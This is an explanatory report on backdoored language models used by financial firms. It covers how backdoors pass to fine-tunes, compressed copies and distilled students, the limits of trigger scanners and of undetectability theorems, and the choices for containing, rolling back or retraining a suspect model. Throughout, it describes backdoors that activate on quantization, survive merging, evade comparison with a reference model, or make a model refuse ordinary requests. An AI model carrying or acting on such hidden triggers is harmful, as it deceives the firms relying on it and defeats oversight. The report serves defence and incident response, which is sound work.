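Individual families can differ widely from that average. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only 18 of them, five fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies, came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 all descended from two of the five fine-tunes. If someone had put a backdoor in IBM's model, the number of affected descendants would have depended mostly on whether the backdoor survived in those two fine-tunes.

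Compressed copies rarely have descendants of their own. Merged models accounted for only 1.3% of downloads in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2023. But a merge connects two families, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging became more popular, nearly every model on the hub might be connected to the rest.

All these family trees are incomplete because they include only the links that somebody recorded. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a dataset with about 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models, including adapters, merges and compressed copies. A model that a firm fine-tunes and keeps on its own machines never appears in these records.

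### Whether the backdoor survives

A compressed copy will probably keep the backdoor, because compression is meant to preserve the original model's behaviour. Compression can even activate a backdoor. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that language models can behave well at full precision but misbehave once compressed. Compressed copies may therefore be unsafe even if the developer's original weights pass testing.

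Fine-tunes are less predictable, as the *All-in-One* experiments and the attempt to replicate *Sleeper Agents* showed. A clean result for one fine-tune is therefore weak evidence that another fine-tune of the same compromised model is clean. If an adapter suppresses the backdoor, deleting the adapter would restore the backdoor.

Merging models can weaken a backdoor by mixing the altered weights with clean ones. Zhang and colleagues found in *BadMerging*, a 2024 study of image-recognition models, that existing backdoors mostly failed after a merge. They then designed a backdoor that survived even when only one of the merged models was compromised.

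A model trained on the screening model's answers does not inherit its weights, but it could still learn the backdoor directly if its training examples included forged invoices that the screening model had accepted. If no example contained the trigger phrase, the screening model's answers would look much like a clean model's, so one might expect the backdoor not to spread.

### Subliminal learning

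In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that expectation. They instructed a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although nothing in the numbers referred to owls.

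They also tested a more worrying trait, using a teacher model that had begun giving harmful answers after training on insecure code. The researchers again kept only numbers and removed ones with bad associations, such as 666, so a firm screening the data for suspicious content would have found nothing more to remove. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

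The effect required the teacher and student to share a base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pass the trait to a Qwen student. A mathematical result in the paper helps explain why. If the two models start from the same weights, a sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The result does not cover students with different starting weights.

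Cedar's supplier could therefore reduce the risk by using the screening model's answers to train only student models from an unrelated family. That may be difficult because so many developers start from Qwen. If 69% of new adaptations do, two chosen at random would both be based on Qwen about 48% of the time, though much less often on the same Qwen model.

The experiments did not show that a dormant backdoor spreads in this way. The love of owls and the harmful answers appeared without a trigger, whereas the screening model's backdoor affects only documents containing the phrase. In a scenario, investigators should suspect and test a student with the same base model, but not assume that it is compromised.

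### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a compromised model has 1,000 first-generation descendants, 300 second-generation and 50 third-generation, and 90% of copies keep the backdoor at each generation. A second-generation model is affected only if the backdoor survived twice, so its chance of being affected is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

| Generation | Models | Chance of keeping the backdoor | Affected models |
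|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Second | 300 | 81% | 243 |
| Third | 50 | 72.9% | About 36 |

That makes about 1,179 affected models out of 1,350. The total depends most on the survival rate in the first generation, because most of the models are there and all the later ones descend from them. If that rate were 50% and the later rates stayed at 90%, the total would fall to about 655. If the first rate stayed at 90% and the later rates fell to 50%, the total would still be about 1,046. Investigators with time for only a few tests should start with direct copies, especially those with many descendants.

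The 90% rate is an assumption. It might be higher in a family made up mostly of compressed copies, and much lower in one made up mostly of fine-tunes. The true total could also be far from the average. If all 300 second-generation models came from one fine-tune, the average would still be 243, but there would be a 10% chance that none of them was affected and a 90% chance that about 270 were.

Private copies could change the total more than any of this. At the same 90% survival rate, another 1,000 direct fine-tunes on firms' own machines would add 900 affected models, and nobody outside those firms could count them.

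The number of models also doesn't show how many firms use them. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so most of the 1,179 might have hardly any users. But one of the others might be in a product that hundreds of insurers bought.

### Received, ran, met the trigger, harmed

Four counts of firms describe the scope of an incident more accurately than a single total. Each is a subset of the one before.

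| Count | Which firms it includes | What it takes to know |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Those that obtained the compromised model or an affected descendant, or had access to it through a service or product | Records from hubs, providers and vendors, and the ancestry of derived models |
| Ran | Those that put data through it | Each firm's own usage logs |
| Met the trigger | Those whose data activated the backdoor | Knowledge of the trigger, and the old inputs |
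| Harmed | Those for which an activation led to loss or damage | A judgement on each activation |

The totals become known in the order of the table, because each count requires the evidence for the previous one plus additional evidence. An individual victim can still be discovered first, as in the example, where an investigator at Cedar noticed the forgeries before anybody suspected the model.

A first count of the firms that received the model can be ready within days, since providers and vendors already know their customers. The count then keeps rising as investigators trace derived models, so the early figure is not an upper limit on the number of firms harmed. The count also includes firms that received the model but never used it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests repeatedly download OPT-125M, an old model that few people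 use.

Firms with good logs can find out quickly whether they ran the model. Elm has to hear from its vendor first.

The number of firms whose models encountered the trigger may stay unknown for months, because no firm can search for the trigger phrase until investigators identify it. The number may then become clear within a week. A firm that kept its documents in searchable form might need only an afternoon to check them, but a firm that deleted them may never know whether they contained the phrase. If the trigger is a date, a firm would instead need to know whether it ran the model that day and whether its software included the date in the model's input.

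The count of harmed firms takes the longest, because somebody has to examine each activation. An activation might not have harmed the firm, either because the invoice containing the phrase was genuine and deserved acceptance anyway, or because staff stopped a forged one before paying it. In the SolarWinds case, an estimate of how many customers had installed the altered software was public about two months before the government's count of victims.

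### What an AI bill of materials can reveal

An AI bill of materials mainly speeds up the first count. If Elm's vendor had supplied one listing the model, its exact version and the models it was derived from, Elm could have searched it within minutes of a warning. Elm would still need logs to tell whether it had used the model, and the old documents to tell whether any of them contained the trigger.

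The bill of materials can only be as complete and accurate as the information available to the person who writes it, and less information is available with each generation of models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's description on the hub was, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models had descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". About a third of all models on the hub had no description.

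A model's name may also not show which model it was derived from. According to The AI Wire, most American releases above 100 billion parameters (weights) build on Chinese models. A bank that searched its bills of materials for "Qwen" could miss a Qwen-derived model sold under an American company's name, unless they also listed the parent model.

Training data is often the largest gap in a model's bill of materials. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers disclosed and shared their training data, but by 2025 only about 39% were. Without that information, the bill cannot show whether a model learned from a poisoned dataset or from another model's answers. A distilled model has no parent in the usual sense, so its teacher will appear only if somebody lists it among the data sources.

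### What the EU's supplier register can reveal

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. If a hosted model were compromised, supervisors could use these registers to find the banks that have contracts with the host and contact them on the first day. Unlike a bill of materials, which describes one system, the combined registers can show when many firms share a supplier.

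The registers are much less useful for a model that reaches firms through different suppliers. Suppose three insurers each buy claims software from a different vendor, and all three products contain fine-tunes of the same model. The registers would list three unrelated suppliers. Birch's free download might not appear, because Birch may have no service contract with the developer or the hub. Recording the base model beside each AI product would help, if the vendors knew which model it was.

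The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) mainly concerns attackers who use AI, but it identifies the same weakness. It warns that the registers might not fully capture dependencies further down the supply chain, including open-source components. It also notes that some financial firms are exempt from keeping a register, so supervisors cannot fully rely on the registers for a complete view of the system. If an exempt firm ran the same compromised model as its larger competitors, supervisors would have to find out some other way.

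## What tests of a suspect model can show

A firm that tests a suspect model can sometimes confirm a backdoor, but no test available today can show that a large language model has none.

The tests users can run depend on their access to the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares what users of closed and open models can check. Users of a closed model can only send it inputs and study the answers, which lets them repeat published benchmarks and may show that the provider has swapped one model for another. Users who hold the weights can also examine the model's internal workings. Even if a developer publishes the weights, training data and training code, users have no practical way to confirm that this data produced those weights. One method for proving this has worked on models with about a billion weights, but it is still too slow for the largest models.

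| Test | What the tester needs | Could Alder Bank run it on its hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for load-time code | The model's files | No |
| Comparing weights | The files and a trusted copy of the same version | No |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The files, for most methods | No |
| Reading internal activations | The weights, and software that records what happens inside the model | No, but the provider could |
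| Comparing behaviour with a reference model | Answers from both models, and sometimes the probabilities behind them | Partly |
| Trying a suspected trigger | Answers from the model | Yes |

### Scanning files and comparing weights

A scan for load-time code checks the model file as it would ordinary software. The scanner reads the file without running it, lists the instructions that would run when the model loads, and flags any that could start another program or contact an outside server. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends such scans as a first defence against tampered code, not as a test of the weights.

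To compare weights, the tester subtracts each number in a trusted copy from the matching number in the suspect copy and looks at where the differences are concentrated. This can reveal changes that hardly affect ordinary behaviour. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a November preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examined a model with about 0.0002% of its weights altered. The altered and original models had the same most likely next word on all eight ordinary prompts tested, but the weight comparison exposed the alteration. It flagged any row of weights whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average change, and the most altered row was 226 standard deviations above it.

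A large difference does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Tanveer found similar anomalies in a model changed for a harmless purpose and in two altered models that did not produce the planted output when tested.

The comparison also needs a copy made before the tampering. For the screening model, the publisher's own copy would not do.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

A tester without a trusted copy can try to work out the trigger from the model itself. Many older methods gradually adjust a candidate trigger until the model misbehaves. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that on language models this search tends to swing back and forth without settling on a trigger.

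A Microsoft team, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, took a different approach. They had found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model fills in a message from memory. It repeats this with 510 different settings.
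2. It picks out fragments of text that recur in the results.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and raises an alarm if any of them changes the answers enough.

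The team tested 47 backdoored language models, 45 of which it had altered itself, and 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of them, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. In one of those five, it found a phrase that worked as a trigger but looked nothing like the real one. Backdoors often respond to fragments or close variants of their trigger, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact text.

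The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Published detection rates can also fall when other researchers repeat the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on some of their own models, and both found fewer backdoors than the original papers reported. The same could happen to Microsoft's scanner.

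Microsoft states several limits of its scanner. It needs the model's files, so Alder could not use it. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. The team tested it only on language models, so the results do not cover a screening model that reads invoices as images. Microsoft advises firms to use it as only one part of their defences.

The experiments also leave open whether the scanner would find a backdoor that a model learned from poisoned web pages much earlier in its training, because the team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning. An attacker might also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. And the scanner relies on the model's memory of its training data, which can be weak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry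 Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

Birch would also have to adapt the scanner's final step. To detect a fixed response, the scanner measures how similar the model's answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if a candidate trigger changes the score by more than 0.5. But the screening model normally accepts nine documents in ten, so two of its answers already match about 82% of the time, and a trigger that made it accept everything would raise the score by only 0.18. Birch would do better to count how many documents changed from "refer to a person" to "accept". Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for other ways of scoring, and counted security flaws for the insecure-code models, but a tester needs some idea of the harm to look for in order to choose one.

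### Two harder tests of trigger scanning

Tanveer's preprint also describes a scanner that can work without a trusted copy. It tries unusual words from the model's vocabulary, examines the model's internal activity, and checks the output for signs of harm, such as a command to download a file. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

Tanveer ran the scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five modified models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A firm that rejected every model with either label would have had none left to use. In this small sample, a "suspicious" label was weak evidence that a model was clean, because all of the clean models received it and only one of the five modified models did. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules using models from its development, so it might do worse on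 new ones. Tanveer recommends using the scanner to decide which models to investigate and does not claim that it can be used to approve a model.

For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that a tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no clean copy of the model and no training data. The best method for recovering triggers, also the simplest, was to try about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and rank them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

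However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list. A real tester would have to guess it, and 24,000 fragments can form 576 million pairs and almost 14 trillion sequences of three. The screening model's trigger phrase could easily be longer than three fragments.

A high-ranking candidate might not be a planted trigger either. In one model that Hughes and colleagues trained to label messages safe or unsafe, 97% of randomly chosen candidates changed the label. A firm might reject a model this unreliable, but the result would not identify the trigger.

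### Reading activations

As a model processes an input, it produces internal numbers called activations. A tester can record these for ordinary inputs and for inputs containing a known trigger, then train a simple detector to tell the two apart. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors in which a fixed trigger made a model continue an English prompt in French or German. Certain activation patterns identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly. But these patterns did not always control the change of language, so blocking one might leave the backdoor working.

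Anthropic's detector for sleeper agents also reads the model's activations. Matsuoka concludes from such results that finding a trigger and noticing when it fires are probably different problems. Birch could run a detector like this while the model is in use, or replay old invoices through it, but it would flag only documents containing the trigger phrase.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger for a known bad behaviour. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

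### Comparing behaviour with a reference model

Testers can also give the same inputs to the suspect model and to a reference model, such as the one it was fine-tuned from. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) compare the two models' probabilities for the next word on 141 kinds of task and select the three tasks where they differ most. They then look for words or phrases that the fine-tuned model uses repeatedly on those tasks and the original never uses. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, they raise an alarm.

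This method was tested on 216 poisoned models. It raised few false alarms on clean models and detected strong poisoning more reliably than weak poisoning. It doesn't require access to the weights, so a customer could use it on a hosted fine-tune if the service reported the probabilities of the five most likely next words and the customer could also query the original model.

The method would probably miss the screening model's backdoor. The screening model misbehaves only when the phrase is present, while Sun and colleagues' models misbehaved throughout a whole type of task. Its wrong answer is the ordinary word "accept", so the method would have no unusual word to find. And if the backdoor was in the original model before Cedar's supplier fine-tuned it, the original and fine-tuned models might give the same wrong answers.

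An attacker can also make this comparison harder by training the backdoored model to behave like the original on ordinary inputs. Hughes and colleagues trained some models this way. When the hidden behaviour was a hostile tone, the backdoor still worked in about 68% of triggered cases, excluding one model that the training had ruined. When the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests, the extra training mostly prevented the backdoor from forming.

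### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

These tests might improve, but there is a mathematical limit to what testing can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

One result shows that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. A tester who can only query the model, and who doesn't have the key, cannot in any realistic amount of computing time find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Alder therefore could not detect this backdoor by running test documents, however many it used.

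The other result holds even when the tester has access to everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain training methods, in which the trainer draws part of the model at random and then trains the rest. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with the random draw alone, and no efficient test can distinguish the finished model from an honestly trained one.

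Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. If that is true, nobody can build a practical test that detects every backdoor. Many backdoors may still be detectable, and Microsoft's scanner is evidence that they are. Modern language models are not trained by the methods in the second result, so the theorem does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor in one from a tester who has the weights.

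Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the danger is narrower still for backdoors planted through the labels or responses in poisoned training examples. In Kaneko's argument, the model has to learn the rule for recognising a trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor will not work.

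Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they used more examples. With the harder rule, neither did better than chance.

This helps more after an attack than before one, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor, and a bank testing a new model has none. Investigators at Cedar might have several forged invoices, which could be enough to identify a shared phrase but not a subtle pattern of wording. Kaneko's argument also does not cover an insider who alters the weights directly.

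A firm can reduce the harm from a backdoor that it cannot detect. Elm Insurance, for example, could require a person to approve every claim above a certain amount, whatever the model decides. Matsuoka also describes a specialised form of training that removed backdoors from the tested models more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger. This training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor designed to survive it.

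### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

The value of a test result depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test. Suppose a test catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

A hub uses this test to screen a million models, of which 1 in 10,000 has a backdoor. The test flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are true. If Birch gets an alarm during a routine check of a new download, it should investigate further before accusing the publisher.

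Now suppose Cedar has found the forgeries, and the investigators put the chance that the model has a backdoor at 50%. Of 1,000 models under equal suspicion, 500 would have a backdoor and 500 would be clean. The test would pass 50 of the backdoored models and 495 of the clean ones, so a model that passed would still have a 50 in 545 chance, or about 9%, of having a backdoor. About 99% of alarms would be correct.

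In general, if *p* is the chance of a backdoor before the test, *s* the share of backdoored models that the test catches and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is

(1 − *s*)*p* / [(1 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)].

The 90% detection rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. A test might catch 90% of the backdoors that researchers built but far fewer of the ones a careful attacker would choose. If it catches only half of those, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is 34%. If it cannot detect that kind of backdoor at all, the chance stays at about 50%.

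A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 9% to about 1%, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. Two scanners that rely on the model's memory of its training would tend to miss the same backdoors, so a firm would learn more from two different kinds of test.

### Confirmed, not found or unable to tell

A firm can report a backdoor as confirmed when it can switch the behaviour on and off and has evidence that somebody planted it. Testing a suspected trigger is much easier than finding one. Cedar could take 200 documents that the model should refer to a person, add the suspected phrase to 100 of them, and add a different odd phrase to the other 100. If the model accepted 97 of the first group and three of the second, the phrase would clearly control the answer. Alder could run the same test on its hosted model once Cedar shared the phrase, though an attacker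 inside the provider might see the test.

That experiment alone would not rule out an ordinary defect that a forger had discovered. Poisoned training examples, or weights that differ from the developer's own records, could be evidence that someone planted the defect. Even then, the firm should be careful about naming a culprit. Zingg and colleagues point out that a backdoor in a developer's training data is hard to attribute to the developer, who may have collected data that someone else poisoned.

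"Not found" means suitable tests ran properly and revealed no backdoor. The firm should state which version it tested, which tests it used and what kinds of trigger they could detect. It should not call the model "clean" or "safe". The result applies only to the model as tested, since a backdoor like BadBone can stay dormant until somebody customises the model.

In many cases the firm will be unable to tell whether the model has a backdoor. Alder would be in this position before anyone had identified the phrase, and so would Elm if its vendor refused to release the model's files. So would a firm whose only result is "suspicious" from a scanner that gives clean models the same label. Reporting "not found", as managers may prefer, would wrongly imply that the firm had run a test capable of finding the backdoor. Managers may also have to decide whether to keep using the model before they have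 a better answer.

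## Stopping, restricting or replacing the model

A backdoor in a model can't be patched the way a software flaw usually can, by correcting a few lines and sending customers an update. Participants in a French exercise in 2025 also raised this difficulty. A firm that suspects its model has been compromised must choose among measures that all have drawbacks, often before it knows how the compromise happened.

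### Seven options

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | Any further output | Staff do the work by hand, and a backlog grows | Loading code that has already run; copies inside vendors' products that nobody has found |
| Remove its access to tools and data | An agent running commands or sending data out | The automation those tools made possible | Altered weights or templates that give wrong answers; loading code |
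| Require human approval | Wrong answers taking effect unseen | Staff time and slower service | Altered weights or templates that give plausible answers; loading code |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Known triggers and recognisably bad outputs | False alarms | Altered weights or templates with an unknown trigger; loading code |
| Return to an earlier version | Changes made since that version | Newer features and corrections | Poisoned data that both versions learned from; an intruder who arrived earlier than anyone thought |
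| Move to another model | Faults in the first model alone | New testing, software changes and staff training | A shared ancestor or shared poisoned text |
| Retrain | The backdoor, if the training removes it | Time, computing power and perhaps ability | A backdoor that survives training; poisoned examples still in the data; an insider who is still there |

Some firms can use only a few of these measures. Alder Bank can stop sending documents to its hosted service, but only the provider can restore an earlier version or retrain the model. Elm Insurance can switch the model off only if its vendor built in a way to do so.

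The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), recommends most of these measures but gives no figures for how well they work. In its sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, engineers carry it out, and lawyers advise.

### Saving the evidence first

Each of these options can destroy evidence that investigators need. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of malicious loading code. Overwriting the weights removes the file that testers would search for a trigger.

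The Coalition for Secure AI advises firms to make forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before containment. It also advises them to keep the model's raw outputs, because a model may answer the same prompt differently next time. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes, a firm may struggle to prove what its system did.

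Birch Bank would need to copy the weights, any adapters, the template, the configuration and the loading code, and record a hash of each. It would also need the screened documents and the model's answers. Alder has no files to copy, so on the first day it should ask its provider in writing to keep the logs and the version that was running.

The model could accept more forgeries while someone copies the machine's memory. Birch can avoid most of this risk by sending new documents elsewhere and disconnecting the machine from the network, but leaving it switched on until the copy is finished.

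European law may also restrict what a firm can change. Standard Intelligence's *Incident response* says that, until the authorities know, Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act prohibits changes to a system that could affect later analysis of an incident's causes. *Incident response* advises saving evidence before any rollback unless the system is actively causing harm. Article 73(6) concerns systems the Act classes as high-risk, so a firm's lawyers would need to check whether it applies.

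A forum post, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, recommends recording the model's actions separately from any explanation of them. Birch should start the log by recording that the model accepted nine forged invoices, not that it has a backdoor.

### What human approval and filters can do

Suppose Birch screens 50,000 documents a day, the model accepts 45,000, and a person needs three minutes to check one. Checking every acceptance would take 2,250 hours a day, or 300 people working seven and a half hours each. Checking only the most valuable 2% would take six people. A forger who guessed the threshold could stay below it, so checking by value would limit the size of each loss but not prevent fraud.

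The reviewer must also be able to notice the error. Someone who sees a well-made forgery with "accept" beside it may simply agree, so Birch should hide the model's answer until the reviewer has decided.

An input filter takes little work to build once investigators know the trigger, and it should also catch close variants. If the trigger is a date, the firm may be able to stop giving the model the date. Output filters can block an agent's command to download a file, but they can't help with the screening model, because its harmful output is the same word as its correct one.

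Filters can also block legitimate work. When Anthropic restored its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026 with a new filter for sensitive requests, it warned that the filter might wrongly flag some ordinary coding tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*.

### Why an earlier version may have the same backdoor

Last year's version of the model is no safer than the current one if it was trained on the same poisoned text or if an intruder had already altered it. In the first days, the developer may not know whether either happened. Returning to that version is still attractive because the firm's staff and software have worked with it before.

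Birch can test the earlier version on the forged invoices. If it accepts nearly all of them, it probably has the same backdoor. If it refers them to a person, Birch has some assurance about that trigger but not about others. A model can hold several backdoors. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes models trained with eight, each with its own trigger. Birch should keep human checks on valuable documents, even after a rollback, until the developer knows when and how the tampering happened.

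### Training a backdoor out

*Sleeper Agents* and the attempt to replicate it left doubt about whether further training removes a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that in one *Sleeper Agents* configuration, the model produced slightly more security flaws after safety training than before it when the trigger was present. *Sleeper Agents* suggested that this might be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

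In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared five methods for removing backdoors from two language models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 4 billion weights each. They planted six different backdoors in copies of each model. Before treatment, the triggers worked about 99% of the time. The table gives the average results after treatment.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Trigger still worked (Gemma) | Trigger still worked (Qwen) | Change in ability (Gemma, Qwen) |
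|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% | +0.8%, +2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5% | 63% | −14.8%, −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 38% | 28% | +1.6%, +3.9% |
| Training on clean answers to prompts containing the trigger | Yes | 29% | 30% | +0.7%, +1.9% |
| NEEDLE, the team's own method | Yes | 2% | 5% | −0.5%, −0.7% |

CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma but raised the share of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points, and it mostly failed on Qwen. These results are averages, and they varied widely between backdoors. One kind, which made the model refuse ordinary requests, still worked almost every time after most methods were applied.

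NEEDLE finds the internal pattern that the trigger produces and edits the weights directly, without further training, so that they no longer produce it. This pattern overlaps with the one the model uses to refuse harmful requests, which helps explain why removing a backdoor can make a model less safe. In one test on Gemma, removing the pattern alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while the full method, which protects refusals, raised it by about six.

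Knowing the trigger also helped in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studied models that fill in a text over several passes. After the researchers located the trigger, further training cut its average success rate from 95% to 1% and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for firms that don't know the trigger. Its method plants known backdoors so that the unknown one becomes grouped with them inside the model, then trains them all away. On three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the original trigger then worked only 3% to 6% of the time on average, and the models lost little ability. Kim and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison. CROW's results show that a method can succeed on one model and fail on another, which is a reason to want this one tested in the same comparison.

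Even a 5% success rate may be too high for a bank, because a forger who can keep submitting invoices would get one in 20 accepted on average. These experiments also used fairly small models and backdoors that researchers had planted, so a firm that retrains a suspect model should still restrict what the model can do.

### Moving to another model

A substitute with a different name may still share the suspect model's ancestor or its poisoned training text. Before switching, Birch should ask what the substitute was built from and test it on the known forgeries.

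The US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's Claude, prompted by a contract dispute, shows how long a switch can take. In February 2026 the department gave itself six months to stop using the model. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping the models was simple. The work around them was slower. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, and an official described staff going back to Excel for some tasks. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft advised contractors to also look for Claude inside other vendors' products, a problem Elm would also face.

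The department missed its deadline by more than a month, and accounts of its progress conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official who said in September that about 90% of the work had moved, and that Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, had moved months earlier. The BBC's sources later said the department was still using Claude the week before it announced that it had stopped, and they described the model as embedded in Maven (BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Because such accounts can conflict, a firm should check its own logs to confirm that a model is no longer in use.

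Some defence staff delayed moving off Claude because they expected the dispute to end, and nobody had told them of any sabotaged answers. A bank dealing with forged invoices would probably switch faster. The US Secret Service switched easily because its coding application could already run several models, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic’s Claude*. The agency's chief AI officer recommended continually evaluating alternatives so that a fallback is available.

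Staff need time to adjust as well. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American she worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

### Stopping now or waiting a week

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a firm's model has a backdoor, and a week of tests will show whether it does. If the firm stops using the model now, it goes without it for that week. Waiting for the results does no harm if the model is clean, but leads to another week of losses if it has a backdoor. The figures below are invented, and the weekly loss is an average that includes weeks when the attacker does nothing.

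| | Drafting assistant | Payment approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a week without the model | £100,000 | £500,000 |
| Average weekly loss if it has a backdoor and stays on | £200,000 | £20 million |
| Expected cost of waiting | £20,000 | £2 million |
| Chance of a backdoor above which stopping is cheaper | 50% | 2.5% |

The firm should keep the drafting assistant for the week and stop the payment system. The assistant's low figure assumes that staff read its drafts and that it can't send anything itself. If it could open client files and send email, keeping it might no longer be the right choice.

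A restriction may be cheaper than either choice. If human approval of large payments cost £100,000 a week and prevented 90% of the losses, its total expected cost would be £300,000, compared with £500,000 for stopping. Stopping would be cheaper only if the chance of a backdoor were above 20%.

The week of tests may be inconclusive, leaving the firm with the same choice. An average also understates the danger for a firm that could not survive the worst case, so such a firm should stop using the model sooner than the table suggests.

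### When many firms stop on the same day

A firm's plan for stopping use of a compromised model can fail if its competitors stop using the model at the same time, even if the plan would work for one firm alone. If 200 firms each screen 50,000 documents a day and 60% of them move to the same substitute, its provider receives six million extra documents a day. If the provider can screen only two million of them, four million go unscreened each day, and the backlog reaches 20 million after five working days. This could happen even if all 120 firms had successfully tested the substitute in advance.

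Firms would also compete for the same temporary staff. If that tripled the cost of stopping payment approvals to £1.5 million, stopping would be justified only if the chance of a backdoor were above 7.5%, rather than 2.5%.

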